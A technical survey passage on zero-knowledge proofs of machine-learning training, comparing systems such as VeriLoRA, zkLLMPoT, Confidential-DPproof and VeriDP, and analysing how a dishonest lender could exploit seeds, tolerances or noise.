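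The order of multiplication matters too. The gradient for B is Xᵀ · E · Aᵀ, and computing E · Aᵀ first gives a matrix with only 8 columns, which avoids computing the full G. The first system to prove LoRA fine-tuning nevertheless computes G in full for every matrix it adapts.

### VeriLoRA

That system is VeriLoRA, which Liao and colleagues first posted in 2025 under the name zkLoRA. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the final version, appeared at NDSS, a computer security conference. A transformer's attention layers multiply their input by query, key and value matrices, and VeriLoRA adapts only the value matrices. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, rank-8 adapters would have about 2.1 million weights, or 0.03% of the total.

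The prover uses sumcheck for matrix products and additions, and lookup arguments for most other operations. Before looking up a value of the activation function SwiGLU, it rescales the input by division so that it fits the table, and it uses further lookups to check the quotient and remainder.

For softmax, VeriLoRA avoids division by moving the denominator into the exponent. Suppose two scores have exponentials of 1 and 2, which add up to 3. Subtracting ln 3 from both scores gives exponentials of 1/3 and 2/3, which are the probabilities. To compute each exponential, the prover splits the shifted score into digits, looks up the exponential of each digit's contribution, and multiplies the results.

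The prover supplies the shift, ln 3, so the proof has to show that it is correct. Liao and colleagues list checks on the digits, the exponentials and their product, but no check that the probabilities add up to 1. Without one, a dishonest prover could subtract ln 6 instead and get 1/6 and 1/3, which would halve the output of that attention step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* includes this check.

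The written protocol has other minor flaws. It gives the gradient for A as G · Bᵀ, but the shapes don't match, since G has 4,096 columns and Bᵀ has 8 rows. It also uses lookups to prove that one matrix is the transpose of another, although sumcheck can handle transposes without any overhead.

The prover links these checks by working back from the output one operation at a time, then opens the commitments to the weights and other values.

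### What VeriLoRA costs

Liao and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Proving one step took 122 to 249 seconds, and checking the proof took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds. Proving the adapter's weight update took at most about 0.2 seconds, so the forward and backward passes took almost all the proving time.

Commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds and were 136 to 233 megabytes in size. The 2025 version of the paper attributes this time to committing to intermediate values, which the prover would have to do again at every step. The 2026 version attributes it to committing to the model's weights, in which case the lender would have to do it only once.

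All these figures are for one mini-batch containing a single example. The protocol produces a separate set of proofs for every step and does not merge them.

Xia and colleagues later measured the same prover at different input lengths. Taotao Wang is an author of both papers, so the test was not independent. The times below exclude the one-off commitment to the weights.

| Model | Input length (tokens) | Proving | Checking | Peak GPU memory |
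|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 64 | 38 s | 11.6 s | 13.6 GB |
| 7B | 512 | 76 s | 17.7 s | 18.5 GB |
| 7B | 2,048 | 253 s | 39.7 s | 39.9 GB |
| 13B | 64 | 45 s | 12.8 s | 20.6 GB |
| 13B | 512 | 95 s | 20.2 s | 27.2 GB |
| 13B | 2,048 | 327 s | 46.9 s | 56.2 GB |

Opening the commitments to the 7B model's fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds at every input length. Opening those to the intermediate values took 6.2 seconds at 64 tokens and 54.6 seconds at 2,048. Freezing the base model therefore helps most with short inputs, because long inputs make the prover spend most of its time on values that change at every step. The longest 13B run used 45 gigabytes of memory by the prover's own count and 56 by external monitoring, so it would not fit on a 40-gigabyte card.

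Checking the proof took 14% to 31% of the proving time, far longer than the few seconds that Liao and colleagues reported. It also took longer than the training step, which they timed at 1.12 seconds for a 7B model. As with the regression proofs, the regulator would save time by re-running the step, but it would need to see the lender's data.

Estimates of the prover overhead vary widely. Liao and colleagues put it at a factor of about 1,000, but their timings for the 3B model, 122 seconds against 0.89, give a factor of 137. Xia and colleagues report factors of 5,000 to 11,100 for the 7B model. The higher figure implies that an ordinary step on 2,048 tokens takes 0.02 seconds. That is too short, because the forward pass alone needs about 14 trillion multiplications, which would take an A100 at least 0.09 seconds, and the backward pass takes as long again. The overhead for that step is therefore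 at most about 1,400, so roughly 1,000 is a reasonable estimate for long inputs.

At 253 seconds per example, proving one pass over 200,000 examples of 2,048 tokens would take a single card about 19 months. Several cards could share the proving, and handling many examples together would spread the work of opening the weights across the batch.

### Binding the proof to rules about data

VeriLoRA proves the arithmetic of a step but has no rules about which examples the lender may use. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, from October 2025, adds such rules. Before training, the lender publishes a commitment to its dataset, a hash of the base model and a hash of a manifest. The manifest lists the permitted data sources and licences, the sampling method and the optimizer settings. Each leaf of the dataset's Merkle tree covers an example and its source, licence and category.

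The lender can draw its mini-batches in two ways. With public sampling, a shared seed determines which examples go into each mini-batch, so the regulator can work out the selection itself. With private sampling, the lender proves that each example belongs to the committed dataset without revealing which one it is. Private sampling raised the proving time by about 6%.

The manifest can also limit how many examples of each category the lender uses in a pass over the data:

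Σₜ M · eₜ ≤ γ

Here eₜ marks the examples drawn at step t, M assigns examples to categories, and γ holds the limits. Suppose the dataset has four examples and only the third is medical. If a step draws the first and third, M · eₜ adds one to the general count and one to the medical count. At the end of the pass, the prover shows that no count exceeds its limit. In the published tests, the limit for medical examples was 600. The rule depends on accurate labels, because the lender could commit to a medical example under the label "general".

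Each step's proof covers the sampling, the gradients and the AdamW update. The merged proof for the whole run takes 181 milliseconds to check on a laptop. When the researchers raised the learning rate or changed an AdamW setting partway through a run, the proof failed. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 2.2% higher than with ordinary LoRA at rank 8.

The protocol accepts any new weight within a set tolerance of the correct value. The tolerance covers rounding and the approximate softmax, and the softmax part alone is 0.003 by default. AdamW typically moves a weight by about the learning rate, which is often around 0.0001 for LoRA. If the tolerance applies to the new weights, as the paper's description implies, a dishonest prover could move each weight 30 times as far as an honest step would, in either direction. Over thousands of steps, it could move the adapter's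 weights to almost any values.

The reported speed is also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't name the base model or give its size. The 16.8 seconds per step mentioned earlier is for rank 8, and rank 16 took 31.2 seconds. Both used inputs of 2,048 tokens and a stated batch size of 64. If each step covers 64 examples, rank 8 takes about 0.26 seconds per example, which is nearly a thousand times as fast as VeriLoRA on a 7B model. Using up to four GPUs instead of one explains only a small part of the difference.

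Doubling the rank increased the proving time by 86%, but it should have little effect if most of the computation involves the frozen matrices. The paper's formula for the number of equations has terms for the trainable weights and for attention, but none for multiplying by the frozen weights. Either the base model was small or the proof covers less of the computation than VeriLoRA's. The 16.8 seconds is therefore not good evidence of how long it takes to prove the fine-tuning of a large model.

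### Other kinds of fine-tuning

There appears to be no working proof yet of full fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning for a large language model.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so the prover can't reuse its commitment to the base model. Committing to a 7B model took 232 seconds in Liao and colleagues' test, and the prover would have to repeat this at every step. AdamW's two running averages would roughly triple the data to commit to. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proposes proving updates to a few selected rows or columns, but says that full fine-tuning still takes a lot of computation to prove.

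In preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* outlines how to replace the loss function for this purpose but does not test the change. A common method, direct preference optimization, compares the probabilities of both answers under the current model and a frozen copy, so the prover would need four forward passes per pair. *VRMaaS* (2026) instead concerns the reward model that scores answers.

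Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model generates its own training examples. The lender can't commit to those in advance, so the proof would also have to show that the current model produced each answer and that the reward was correct. Xia and colleagues list reported speeds for proving generated text that range from 86 tokens a minute for a model with 270 million parameters to 53 tokens a second for one with 31 billion. The faster figure comes from a company's blog post. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about 9 seconds to prove, not counting any proof of the training step.

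### The base model remains unproved

A proof of fine-tuning does not cover how the base model was made. If the base model's developer trained it on stolen records or planted a backdoor in it, an honest fine-tuning run still produces a valid proof.

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the base model is identified only by a published hash. If the model is open, the regulator can download the weights and check that they match the hash. VeriLoRA keeps the base weights secret, which protects a company that fine-tunes its own model. But the regulator then doesn't know the starting weights, which the company could have trained on undeclared data. To show that it started from an open model, the company would have to reveal the random bits in its commitment so that the regulator could recompute the commitment from the public weights. For a private model, the regulator would need separate evidence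 about the earlier training.

If the regulator trusts the base model and mainly wants to limit how far the lender changed it, the lender may not need to prove the training steps. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* starts from commitments to the original and final weights and proves that the difference between the two sets of weights is small, low-rank or confined to a few entries. The proof does not depend on the number of training steps or the data used. However, a rank-8 adapter containing a backdoor would still satisfy a rank-8 limit.

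## Proving the result instead of the process

Tan and colleagues prefer proofs about the finished model mainly for security. Even if the lender proves every training step, it can still run the training many times and choose which run to prove.

### Choosing among honest runs

The lender might want its credit model to refuse one particular applicant. It could train the model with seed 1, check the decision, and try again with seed 2 if the model approves the applicant. If one seed in 200 leads to a refusal, 1,000 runs have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one. The lender could then prove a run that led to a refusal, and the proof would pass because every step of that run is correct.

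Tan and colleagues tested this attack with logistic regression on five datasets. For each dataset, they trained a reference model and 1,000 others that differed only in their seeds, then counted the test records whose predicted class changed from the reference model's with at least one other seed. They called a prediction confident if the reference model's probability was below 0.45 or above 0.55.

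| Dataset | Records | Features | Confident predictions flipped | Other predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 30,162 | 44 | 3.7% | 43.5% |
| Bank | 45,211 | 51 | 3.3% | 45.5% |
| Heart | 246,013 | 121 | 1.5% | 48.9% |
| Chess, smaller sample | 524,287 | 19 | 13.5% | 44.6% |
| Chess, larger sample | 1,048,575 | 19 | 13.4% | 44.6% |

The 13.5% is the share of records for which a cheating prover could find a suitable seed. It does not mean that any single seed flips that many predictions. The threshold for "confident" is also low, since a probability of 0.56 meets it.

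Another result in the same paper makes these figures hard to interpret. On the Adult data, 1,000 models trained for 1,000 epochs (passes over the data) all ended within 0.00001 of the best possible weights. Models that close give almost identical predictions, so choosing among them could not reverse a confident prediction. The models in the seed test must have ended much further from the optimum, although the paper describes the same 1,000-epoch training for both. For logistic regression, the attack seems to work only when training stops early or stays noisy. Deep networks are more vulnerable, because different seeds usually lead to different weights however long they are trained.

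### Taking the choice of seed away from the prover

Supporters of step-by-step proofs can reply that the prover doesn't have to choose the seed. The regulator could send one after the lender has committed to its data and settings. This adds almost nothing to the proof, but the lender can't start training until it receives the seed, so the method doesn't work for a model it has already trained. The proof also convinces only people who trust the regulator. A rejected applicant can't rule out that the regulator and the lender agreed on the seed beforehand, and a second verifier with the same doubt would need a new seed, a new training run and a new proof.

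A public random beacon removes the need to trust the regulator. The US standards institute NIST runs one that publishes 512 random bits every minute. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) notes that anyone can combine these bits with other sources, and the result is random as long as one source is. A lender that could pick any minute's value would have 1,000 seeds to choose from in under 17 hours, so it has to name a future value in advance. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a suitable procedure from audit sampling. Here, the lender would first publish a statement of its commitments and settings, and the seed would be a hash of that statement and a later beacon value. The lender could still publish many slightly different statements, so the regulator would need a register that allows only one per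 model.

With a beacon, too, the lender can't start training until the seed appears. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) deliberately imposes this constraint by taking the seed from the previous block of a blockchain, so a trainer who prepared a model in advance has to train it again.

The third option needs no outside party. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest using the root of the Merkle tree over the committed data as the seed. This prevents a trainer from designing an order of records that pushes the weights toward a target, because any change to the data produces an unrelated order. But the trainer can still search for a seed that gives the desired result. Changing one digit in one record gives a new root and therefore a new seed, so each attempt takes one training run and a little hashing, about the same as choosing seeds freely. Choi and colleagues deliberately allow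 several attempts so that developers can repeat experiments. Their seed is a hash of the dataset and a 32-bit number that the trainer picks, which allows 4.3 billion seeds for the same dataset.

Of these options, only a beacon value named in advance, with one registered commitment per model, both prevents the search and convinces outsiders. The applicant in the example would still have a 1 in 200 chance of being refused solely because of the seed.

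### Closeness to the best model

Tan and colleagues remove the seed from the statement being proved. The prover shows that the committed weights w lie within a small distance ε of w*, the weights with the lowest possible loss on the committed data. They call this property optimum vicinity. Computing w* exactly is usually impossible, but for some models the gradient at w gives an upper bound on the distance between w and w*.

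The loss has to be convex (bowl-shaped), so its slope never falls as a weight increases. It also needs L2 regularization, a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² that discourages large weights. With a single weight, the slope of the penalty is λw, which rises by λ for every unit of w, so the total slope rises by at least λ per unit. The total slope is zero at w*, so at a distance d from w* it is at least λd in size. Dividing the size of the slope by λ therefore gives an upper limit on d.

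With many weights, the same fact becomes

(∇L(w) − ∇L(w*)) · (w − w*) ≥ λ‖w − w*‖²

The gradient at w* is zero, and the product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The left side is therefore at most ‖∇L(w)‖ · ‖w − w*‖, and dividing both sides by λ‖w − w*‖ gives

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ

Take again the one borrower who repaid and has a feature value of 2, with λ = 0.4. The loss and its slope are

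L(w) = ln(1 + e²ʷ) + 0.2w²

L′(w) = 2 · f(2w) + 0.4w

where f is the S-shaped function of logistic regression. At w = −0.8, f(−1.6) is 0.168, so the slope is 0.336 − 0.32 = 0.016. The best weight is at most 0.016 / 0.4 = 0.04 away. It is in fact about −0.817, or 0.017 away. The limit is looser than the true distance because it ignores the curvature of the loss itself.

A limit on the weights also limits the predictions. The slope of f is never more than 0.25, so the predicted probability for a record x differs from the best model's by at most 0.25 · ‖x‖ · ε. For this borrower, the difference is at most 0.25 × 2 × 0.04 = 0.02.

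The proof covers one gradient over the whole dataset, regardless of how the lender found its weights, so the lender does not have to use the declared algorithm. The lender can still affect which model it ends up with by choosing λ, because each value of λ has its own best model. Tan and colleagues chose λ from four values based on accuracy in their tests, but a lender could choose it for other reasons unless the regulator fixed it.

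### Rounding that cannot create a false proof

Fixed-point arithmetic could make the limit too small. If the prover kept two decimal places and always rounded down, f(−1.6) would become 0.16 and the slope would become 0.32 − 0.32 = 0. The proof would then falsely certify −0.8 as the exact optimum.

Interval arithmetic avoids this by storing a lower and an upper bound for every value. Here f(−1.6) becomes [0.16, 0.17]. Doubling it gives [0.32, 0.34], and subtracting 0.32 gives [0, 0.02]. The prover uses the upper bound, which puts the best weight at most 0.02 / 0.4 = 0.05 away. Lower bounds are rounded down and upper bounds are rounded up, so the true value stays inside the interval. Rounding raises the limit here from 0.04 to 0.05, but it can't make the limit smaller than the true distance.

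The S-shaped function needs two approximations, because a single one could err in either direction. Tan and colleagues use one chain of straight lines that stays below the curve and another that stays above it. For positive scores, where the curve bends downward, a line joining two points on the curve lies below it and a tangent lies above it. For negative scores, the reverse is true. The paper's description of how to build the upper chain mistakenly repeats the one for the lower chain, but the plotted errors show that the program built the upper chain correctly.

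With 24 binary digits after the point, rounding and the straight-line approximation together added between 0.0066 and 0.0082 to the limit, mostly because of the approximation. The certified distance for the Adult model was 0.0073, so nearly all of it is an allowance for these errors.

### What the test found

| Dataset | Certified distance ε | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.0073 | 13 min | 4.3 GB |
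| Bank | 0.0084 | 23 min | 11.7 GB |
| Heart | 0.0081 | 4.9 h | 106 GB |
| Chess, smaller sample | 0.0077 | 1.7 h | 139 GB |
| Chess, larger sample | 0.0080 | 3.4 h | 203 GB |

To see how much choice this leaves a dishonest prover, Tan and colleagues drew 1,000 random models within each of several distances from the best one. At a distance of 0.01, no confident predictions flipped, but 10% to 16% of the less confident ones did. At 0.1, up to 3.1% of the confident predictions flipped. Random models understate the danger, since a dishonest prover would move the weights in whichever direction hurt its target most. By the formula above, even the most harmful move at a distance of 0.01 changes the probability by less than 0.05 for any record with ‖x‖ under 20, which includes most but not all of the test records. A change that small, whether random or deliberate, can still flip the prediction for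 an applicant near the 50% line.

The savings depend heavily on the type of circuit. The new method's Boolean circuits, which work on single bits, were up to 246 times smaller than those for proving all 1,000 epochs. Its arithmetic circuits, the kind that sumcheck systems use, needed only 3.7 to 4.6 times fewer multiplications, probably because interval arithmetic needs many comparisons, which take many operations in a finite field. The older approach needs less computation when there are fewer epochs, so in an arithmetic circuit it would need fewer multiplications than the new method for any run shorter than about 220 to 270 epochs. The regression proof by Garg and colleagues covered a single epoch. Tan and colleagues estimate that extending it to 1,000 epochs on data like the Heart set would take 145 hours, about 30 times as long as their own method, but the two use different proof systems.

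They also tested support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin. The Boolean circuits were up to 370 times smaller and the arithmetic ones 13 to 16 times smaller, and the certified distances ranged from 0.007 to 0.061. The published limit covers the weights but not the constant that the model adds to every score, because the penalty leaves that constant out. Unless the proof checks the constant separately, a prover could pick a convenient one, fit the weights to it and still pass.

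### Why the method does not reach ordinary deep networks

The gradient test fails for even a tiny neural network. Take one with two hidden neurons:

output = a₁ · ReLU(b₁x) + a₂ · ReLU(b₂x)

With a = (1, −1) and b = (1, −1), the output always equals x. Swapping the two neurons gives a = (−1, 1) and b = (−1, 1), which computes the same function with different weights. If the task is to reproduce x, both sets of weights are equally good. Halfway between them, every weight is zero and so is every output. The loss is therefore not convex, because a convex loss would be at least as low at the halfway point as at the two solutions.

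A network therefore has no single best set of weights to be near. The neurons in a 10-neuron layer can be ordered in 3.6 million equivalent ways. Worse, when all the weights are zero, every gradient is exactly zero, with or without the penalty, so this useless network would pass the test perfectly.

Some networks have convex reformulations, and Tan and colleagues cite several. Pilanci and Ergen published one for two-layer networks in 2020, and later papers cover certain convolutional networks, deeper ReLU networks and the attention layers of vision transformers. In the two-layer case, each neuron is either on or off for each record, and for a given on-off pattern its output is linear in its weights. The reformulation gives every possible pattern its own weights. The number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of features, and a table the size of the Adult dataset allows up to about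 10¹⁴⁰. A prover could use a sample of the patterns, but would then prove closeness only to the best network within that sample. The penalty in this reformulation also isn't squared, so the limit of gradient over λ doesn't carry over directly.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot apply to the networks whose training Kaizen proves. It works for a logistic regression trained on a frozen network's outputs, because fitting the regression is a convex problem.

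### Proving a score on the auditor's text

zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, does apply to large language models. It proves one equation:

v = L(f(S))

Here f is the committed model, S is text the auditor picks, L is an objective such as a loss, and v is the resulting score. The auditor first fixes the objective and a range of acceptable scores. The trainer then commits to the weights before receiving S. The auditor accepts if the proof passes and v falls within the range.

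The default objective is the next-token loss, which adds up the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token of S. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with 0.25 adds 1.39. To choose a range, the auditor needs to know the loss that training normally achieves. Liang and colleagues cite a case in which further training on biomedical text lowered the loss on unseen biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, and say that each new task needs its own calibration. Using another objective changes only the last part of the circuit. For example, the auditor can measure the loss on a single document, where a very low value suggests that the model memorized it.

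The soundness argument runs backward through the network. If v is false, the check on the last operation either misses the error or leaves a false claim about that operation's inputs or weights. The same applies to each earlier operation, until the false claim concerns either committed values, which the trainer cannot change, or S, which the auditor has. The auditor also rebuilds every lookup table, because a trainer who supplied the tables could replace the activation function. A proof for a model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters contains between 1,166 and 1,926 sumcheck and lookup arguments, and the chance that any of them misses an error is below 1 in 2²⁰⁹. The commitments are weaker and raise the overall chance of a missed error to about 1 in 2¹²⁷.

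These are the timings on an A100 for one sequence of 512 tokens:

| Model | Committing to weights | Proving | Checking | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1.1B | 138 s | 53 s | 0.42 s | 17.3 MiB |
| OPT, 1.3B | 175 s | 59 s | 0.43 s | 17.0 MiB |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3B | 171 s | 41 s | 0.41 s | 16.9 MiB |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 206 s | 42 s | 0.42 s | 19.9 MiB |

Proving a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds. Committing to the model would take about half an hour at the reported rate of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, but the trainer does this only once. Softmax accounts for more than half the proving time in the four smaller models. None of these times depends on how long the model trained.

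The totals are estimates rather than timings of complete proofs. Liang and colleagues timed each kind of operation on made-up data of the right dimensions, interpolated some of the results, and added them up. A sequence of 512 tokens is only about a page of text. If proving time grows in proportion, proving the result of a test on 100 such pages would take about 3.6 hours for the 13-billion-parameter model.

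### What a score reveals about the training data

Despite its name, zkLLMPoT does not prove that training took place. The equation contains no dataset or training step, so a lender could pass the test by downloading an open model and committing to it, or by using a model trained on stolen records. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the statement they prove differs from the standard one, and warn that a certificate does not guarantee provenance. Xia and colleagues classify the system as a training audit rather than a proof of training steps.

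The trainer can also commit to an earlier version of the model and prove that the new one scores better on S. This suggests that the model was trained on similar text in between, but it doesn't show which records the trainer used. A low loss on one document is evidence that the model saw it, but a model can also have a high loss on a document it was trained on.

An average score also would not reveal the choice of seed in the earlier example, because a credit model that the lender picked for refusing one applicant could score as well as any other. Choi and colleagues argue more broadly against relying on tests of the finished model, since a developer can hide a model's capabilities from such tests and an auditor who knows the training data knows better what to look for.

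The auditor could also make the score worthless by leaking S before the trainer commits. Public randomness can help here too. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* cites a proposal to draw reusable public test sets using a lottery or a beacon.

### Process or outcome

Optimum vicinity and zkLLMPoT both certify the result of training, but only optimum vicinity ties the model to its training data. When the loss is convex, the data and λ determine the best model, so honest training should produce a model close to it. For the lender's logistic regression, proving this closeness is a stronger guarantee than proving every training step with a seed the lender chose. Optimum vicinity is unsuitable when the regulator cares about the procedure itself, for instance when training must add random noise to protect privacy, which moves the model away from the optimum.

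A regulator who needs to know which records shaped a deep network still needs evidence about its training. In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) seek a compromise in which a proof ties a language model to datasets certified by their owners, but doesn't cover the whole training process. If a proof omits the training steps, something else has to establish that those datasets produced the weights.

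Neither optimum vicinity nor a step-by-step proof can detect false data. If a developer commits to invented loans, the best model for those loans still passes the optimum-vicinity check. Scoring the model on text or records that the auditor supplies can expose some of the damage. A developer can offer both a step-by-step proof and a score, as Waiwitlikhit and colleagues do in ZkAudit. Scoring one mini-batch takes only a forward pass, so a developer who has already proved thousands of training steps can add a score with little extra computation.

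## Proving that training kept a privacy or fairness rule

A regulator often cares about one rule rather than the whole training run. For example, it may want to know that a lender's credit model reveals almost nothing about any single borrower, or that the model treats two groups of applicants alike. The lender could then prove only that its training kept this rule.

Some rules concern the training process, so no test of the finished model can confirm them. The best-known example is differential privacy, which requires training to add random noise so that no single record has much effect on the result. A weight of −0.1 looks the same whether or not the lender added noise to it. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* proves that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, every differentially private training algorithm has a counterpart that gives no privacy guarantee,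 and no efficient tester can distinguish the two by their outputs, even if the tester can re-run the training on data of its choice.

Auditors can also attack a model to see how much it leaks, but a failed attack does not rule out a better one. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which the theoretical limit on leakage was 8, on the scale defined below, but auditors could demonstrate only 1.6.

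Trainers have a motive to cheat on differential privacy, because the noise it adds makes models less accurate. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that one component of Apple's privacy system uploaded data with the protection switched off.

### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

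Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure, such as 0.00001. Suppose 10% of training runs without a borrower's record produce a model that refuses her next application. If her record replaces someone else's, an ε of 0.55 allows this share to grow by a factor of at most e^0.55, to 17.3%, plus δ. With an ε of 8, the factor is about 2,981, so the share could rise to 100%.

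The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. According to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), companies including Google and Meta have used it. The program computes a separate gradient g for each record in the mini-batch and clips it to a maximum length C:

clipped g = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

Suppose the clipping bound C is 1. A gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so the program multiplies it by 1/5 and gets (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is. The program adds the clipped gradients and gets (0.9, 1.2). It then adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to each entry and divides by the number of records. Clipping limits what one record can contribute, and the noise hides a contribution of that size.

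At each step, the prover has to show that it:

- drew the mini-batch at random
- computed each record's gradient from that record alone
- clipped every gradient to length C
- added noise of the declared size
- updated the weights with the result

Clipping makes the proof longer because DP-SGD needs the norm of each record's gradient before it adds the gradients together. Ordinary training gets the sum of a mini-batch's gradients from one matrix product, which sumcheck handles well.

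The regulator also has to track the privacy budget, the total ε that the run has used so far. It depends on σ, the sampling rate and the number of steps T. If every step used the whole dataset, a standard formula would be

ε = minimum over α > 1 of [T · α/(2σ²) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)]

With σ = 10 and δ = 0.00001, ε reaches 2.5 after 25 steps and 5.3 after 100. Random mini-batches lower these figures because each record is left out of most steps. If a lender secretly put one borrower's record in every mini-batch, the lower figures would not apply to her.

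### Who chooses the noise

A lender that chose its own noise could pick values near zero, or train with many seeds and keep the most accurate model. Choosing seeds is a problem in ordinary training too, but here it also invalidates the privacy guarantee. The regulator can't choose the noise either, because anyone who knows the noise can subtract it.

Shamsabadi and colleagues have the lender and the auditor generate the random seed together. The lender commits to a random string k, and the auditor replies with a random string r. The seed is s = k ⊕ r, which has a 1 wherever the two strings differ, so k = 1011 and r = 0110 give s = 1101. Neither party can control the seed, because the lender cannot change k after seeing r and the auditor never learns k. The lender then proves, without revealing s, that it used s.

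To turn the seed into noise, the proof expands it into pairs of random numbers u₁ and u₂ between 0 and 1 and applies the Box–Muller formula:

z₁ = √(−2 ln u₁) · cos(2πu₂)

z₂ = √(−2 ln u₁) · sin(2πu₂)

With u₁ = 0.5 and u₂ = 0.375, these are −0.83 and 0.83. If σ is 3, the noise is (−2.5, 2.5), and the clipped sum of (0.9, 1.2) becomes (−1.6, 3.7). The noise is larger than the clipped sum in this mini-batch of two records, but averaged over 1,024 records it would be only about 0.003 per weight.

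### Confidential-DPproof

Shamsabadi and colleagues did not try to prove the training of a deep network. They used a network already trained on public images to turn each picture into about 4,000 numbers, and trained only a logistic regression on those numbers. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, with δ = 0.00001, they report:

| Test accuracy | Certified ε | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.18 | 4 h |
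| 88% | 0.28 | 25 h |
| 91% | 0.55 | 100 h |

The longest run had only 225 steps. Proving one record's gradient and clipping took about 1.5 seconds, so a mini-batch of 1,024 takes about 25 minutes. Proving the noise for the whole mini-batch took less than 5 seconds.

The prover shuffles the records and splits them into mini-batches, but the privacy budget formula assumes that each record enters each mini-batch independently. The certified ε therefore doesn't exactly match the training that the proof covers. Shamsabadi and colleagues say that the protocol could switch to independent sampling with negligible overhead. The commitments, like ZKBoost's, work with only one auditor, which is a more lasting restriction.

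### A private regression line

In *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Machine Learning*, Ray and El Jazmi produced a proof that anyone can check, but for a much simpler model, a straight line that predicts a patient's insurance bill from the patient's age. The program computes the slope as the ratio of two sums over the records, and adds noise to both sums and to the line's intercept, with ε = 2 and δ = 0. It runs in a zkVM, a virtual machine that proves it ran ordinary code correctly. The proof system relies on hash functions instead of elliptic curves.

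Ray and El Jazmi proved the training on 60,000 records in 55 minutes on a laptop graphics card, and checking the proof took 47 seconds. They made the 60,000 records by randomly copying from 10,000 distinct ones. The card could handle only 175 records at a time, so they fitted 343 separate lines and averaged them, which generally gives a different line from a single fit to all the data. They also don't describe a joint seed, so unless the verifier controls the randomness in some other way, a dishonest operator could supply noise close to zero.

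### VeriDP

Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriDP*, extended the approach to deep networks. Like Kaizen, VeriDP uses sumcheck and GKR-style proofs for each step and joins them by recursion. The final proof is about 4 kilobytes, and anyone can check it in a few milliseconds. These are the results for 20 mini-batches of 32 examples on one processor core:

| Network | Weights | Proving | Per example | Peak memory |
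|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer | 0.10 million | 53 s | 0.08 s | 0.4 GB |
| Small convolutional | 0.42 million | 218 s | 0.34 s | 0.8 GB |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 86 min | 8.1 s | 4.3 GB |

In other runs, proving took up to about 8.5 seconds per example for ResNet-18. At that rate, proving one pass over the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take nearly five days.

These times may not include proving the gradients. The protocol requires that proof, but the paper lists only four proofs per mini-batch, for clipping, averaging, noise and the weight update. ResNet-18 also took only 24 times as long as the small convolutional network, close to the 26-fold difference in their number of weights, although its forward pass needs about 130 times as many multiplications. If the gradients are unproved, a dishonest lender could put one borrower's data into all 32 vectors before clipping them,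 which would multiply that borrower's influence by 32.

VeriDP replaces the auditor's string r with a hash of the commitment to k and details of the training step, so no auditor has to be online. However, the prover can privately try many values of k before publishing the commitment, looking for one that produces little noise. With millions of weights, no feasible search would find noise that is small everywhere. But with three noise values, as in a single regression line, about a million tries would be enough to make all of them less than 1% of their usual size. To prevent this, Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest publishing the commitment before training and adding a value from a public random beacon to the hash. Their formal definition gives a different formula for the seed, which hashes only public values. If a program used that formula, anyone could recompute the noise and subtract it.

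The noise also looks too coarse. Box–Muller places each pair of noise values at a random distance and angle from zero, but VeriDP takes its sines and cosines from a table of 256 angles. The protocol makes the weights public at every step, so an observer could guess a pair of gradient entries, subtract the guess from the noisy pair, and check whether the remainder lies at one of those angles. A wrong guess would almost never pass. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that approximation errors add a negligible amount to δ, but the amount would be negligible only with a much finer table.

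### Checking fewer gradients

Proving DP-SGD takes no less work than proving the whole training process, because the prover still has to account for every gradient. For models with a convex loss, *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* reduces the work with a different algorithm. Training runs in phases, the first on half of the records, the next on a quarter, and so on. In each phase, the lender finds weights close to the minimum by any method it likes and proves that the gradient there is small, much as in a proof of optimum vicinity. A penalty for moving away from the previous phase's weights limits how far one record can shift the minimum, so a known amount of noise is enough to hide that record's effect. The noise comes from a version of the normal distribution designed for fixed-point numbers.

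For the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, the proof covers 60,000 gradients and took about 3 hours on a laptop. Confidential-DPproof had to prove about 225,000 gradients, which took about 100 hours. The newer proof's test also used 784 numbers per image instead of 3,969, and proving time grows with that number. Fewer gradients and smaller inputs together account for a factor of about 19 out of the total speed-up of about 32, so a good part of the gain comes from the smaller input rather than the method.

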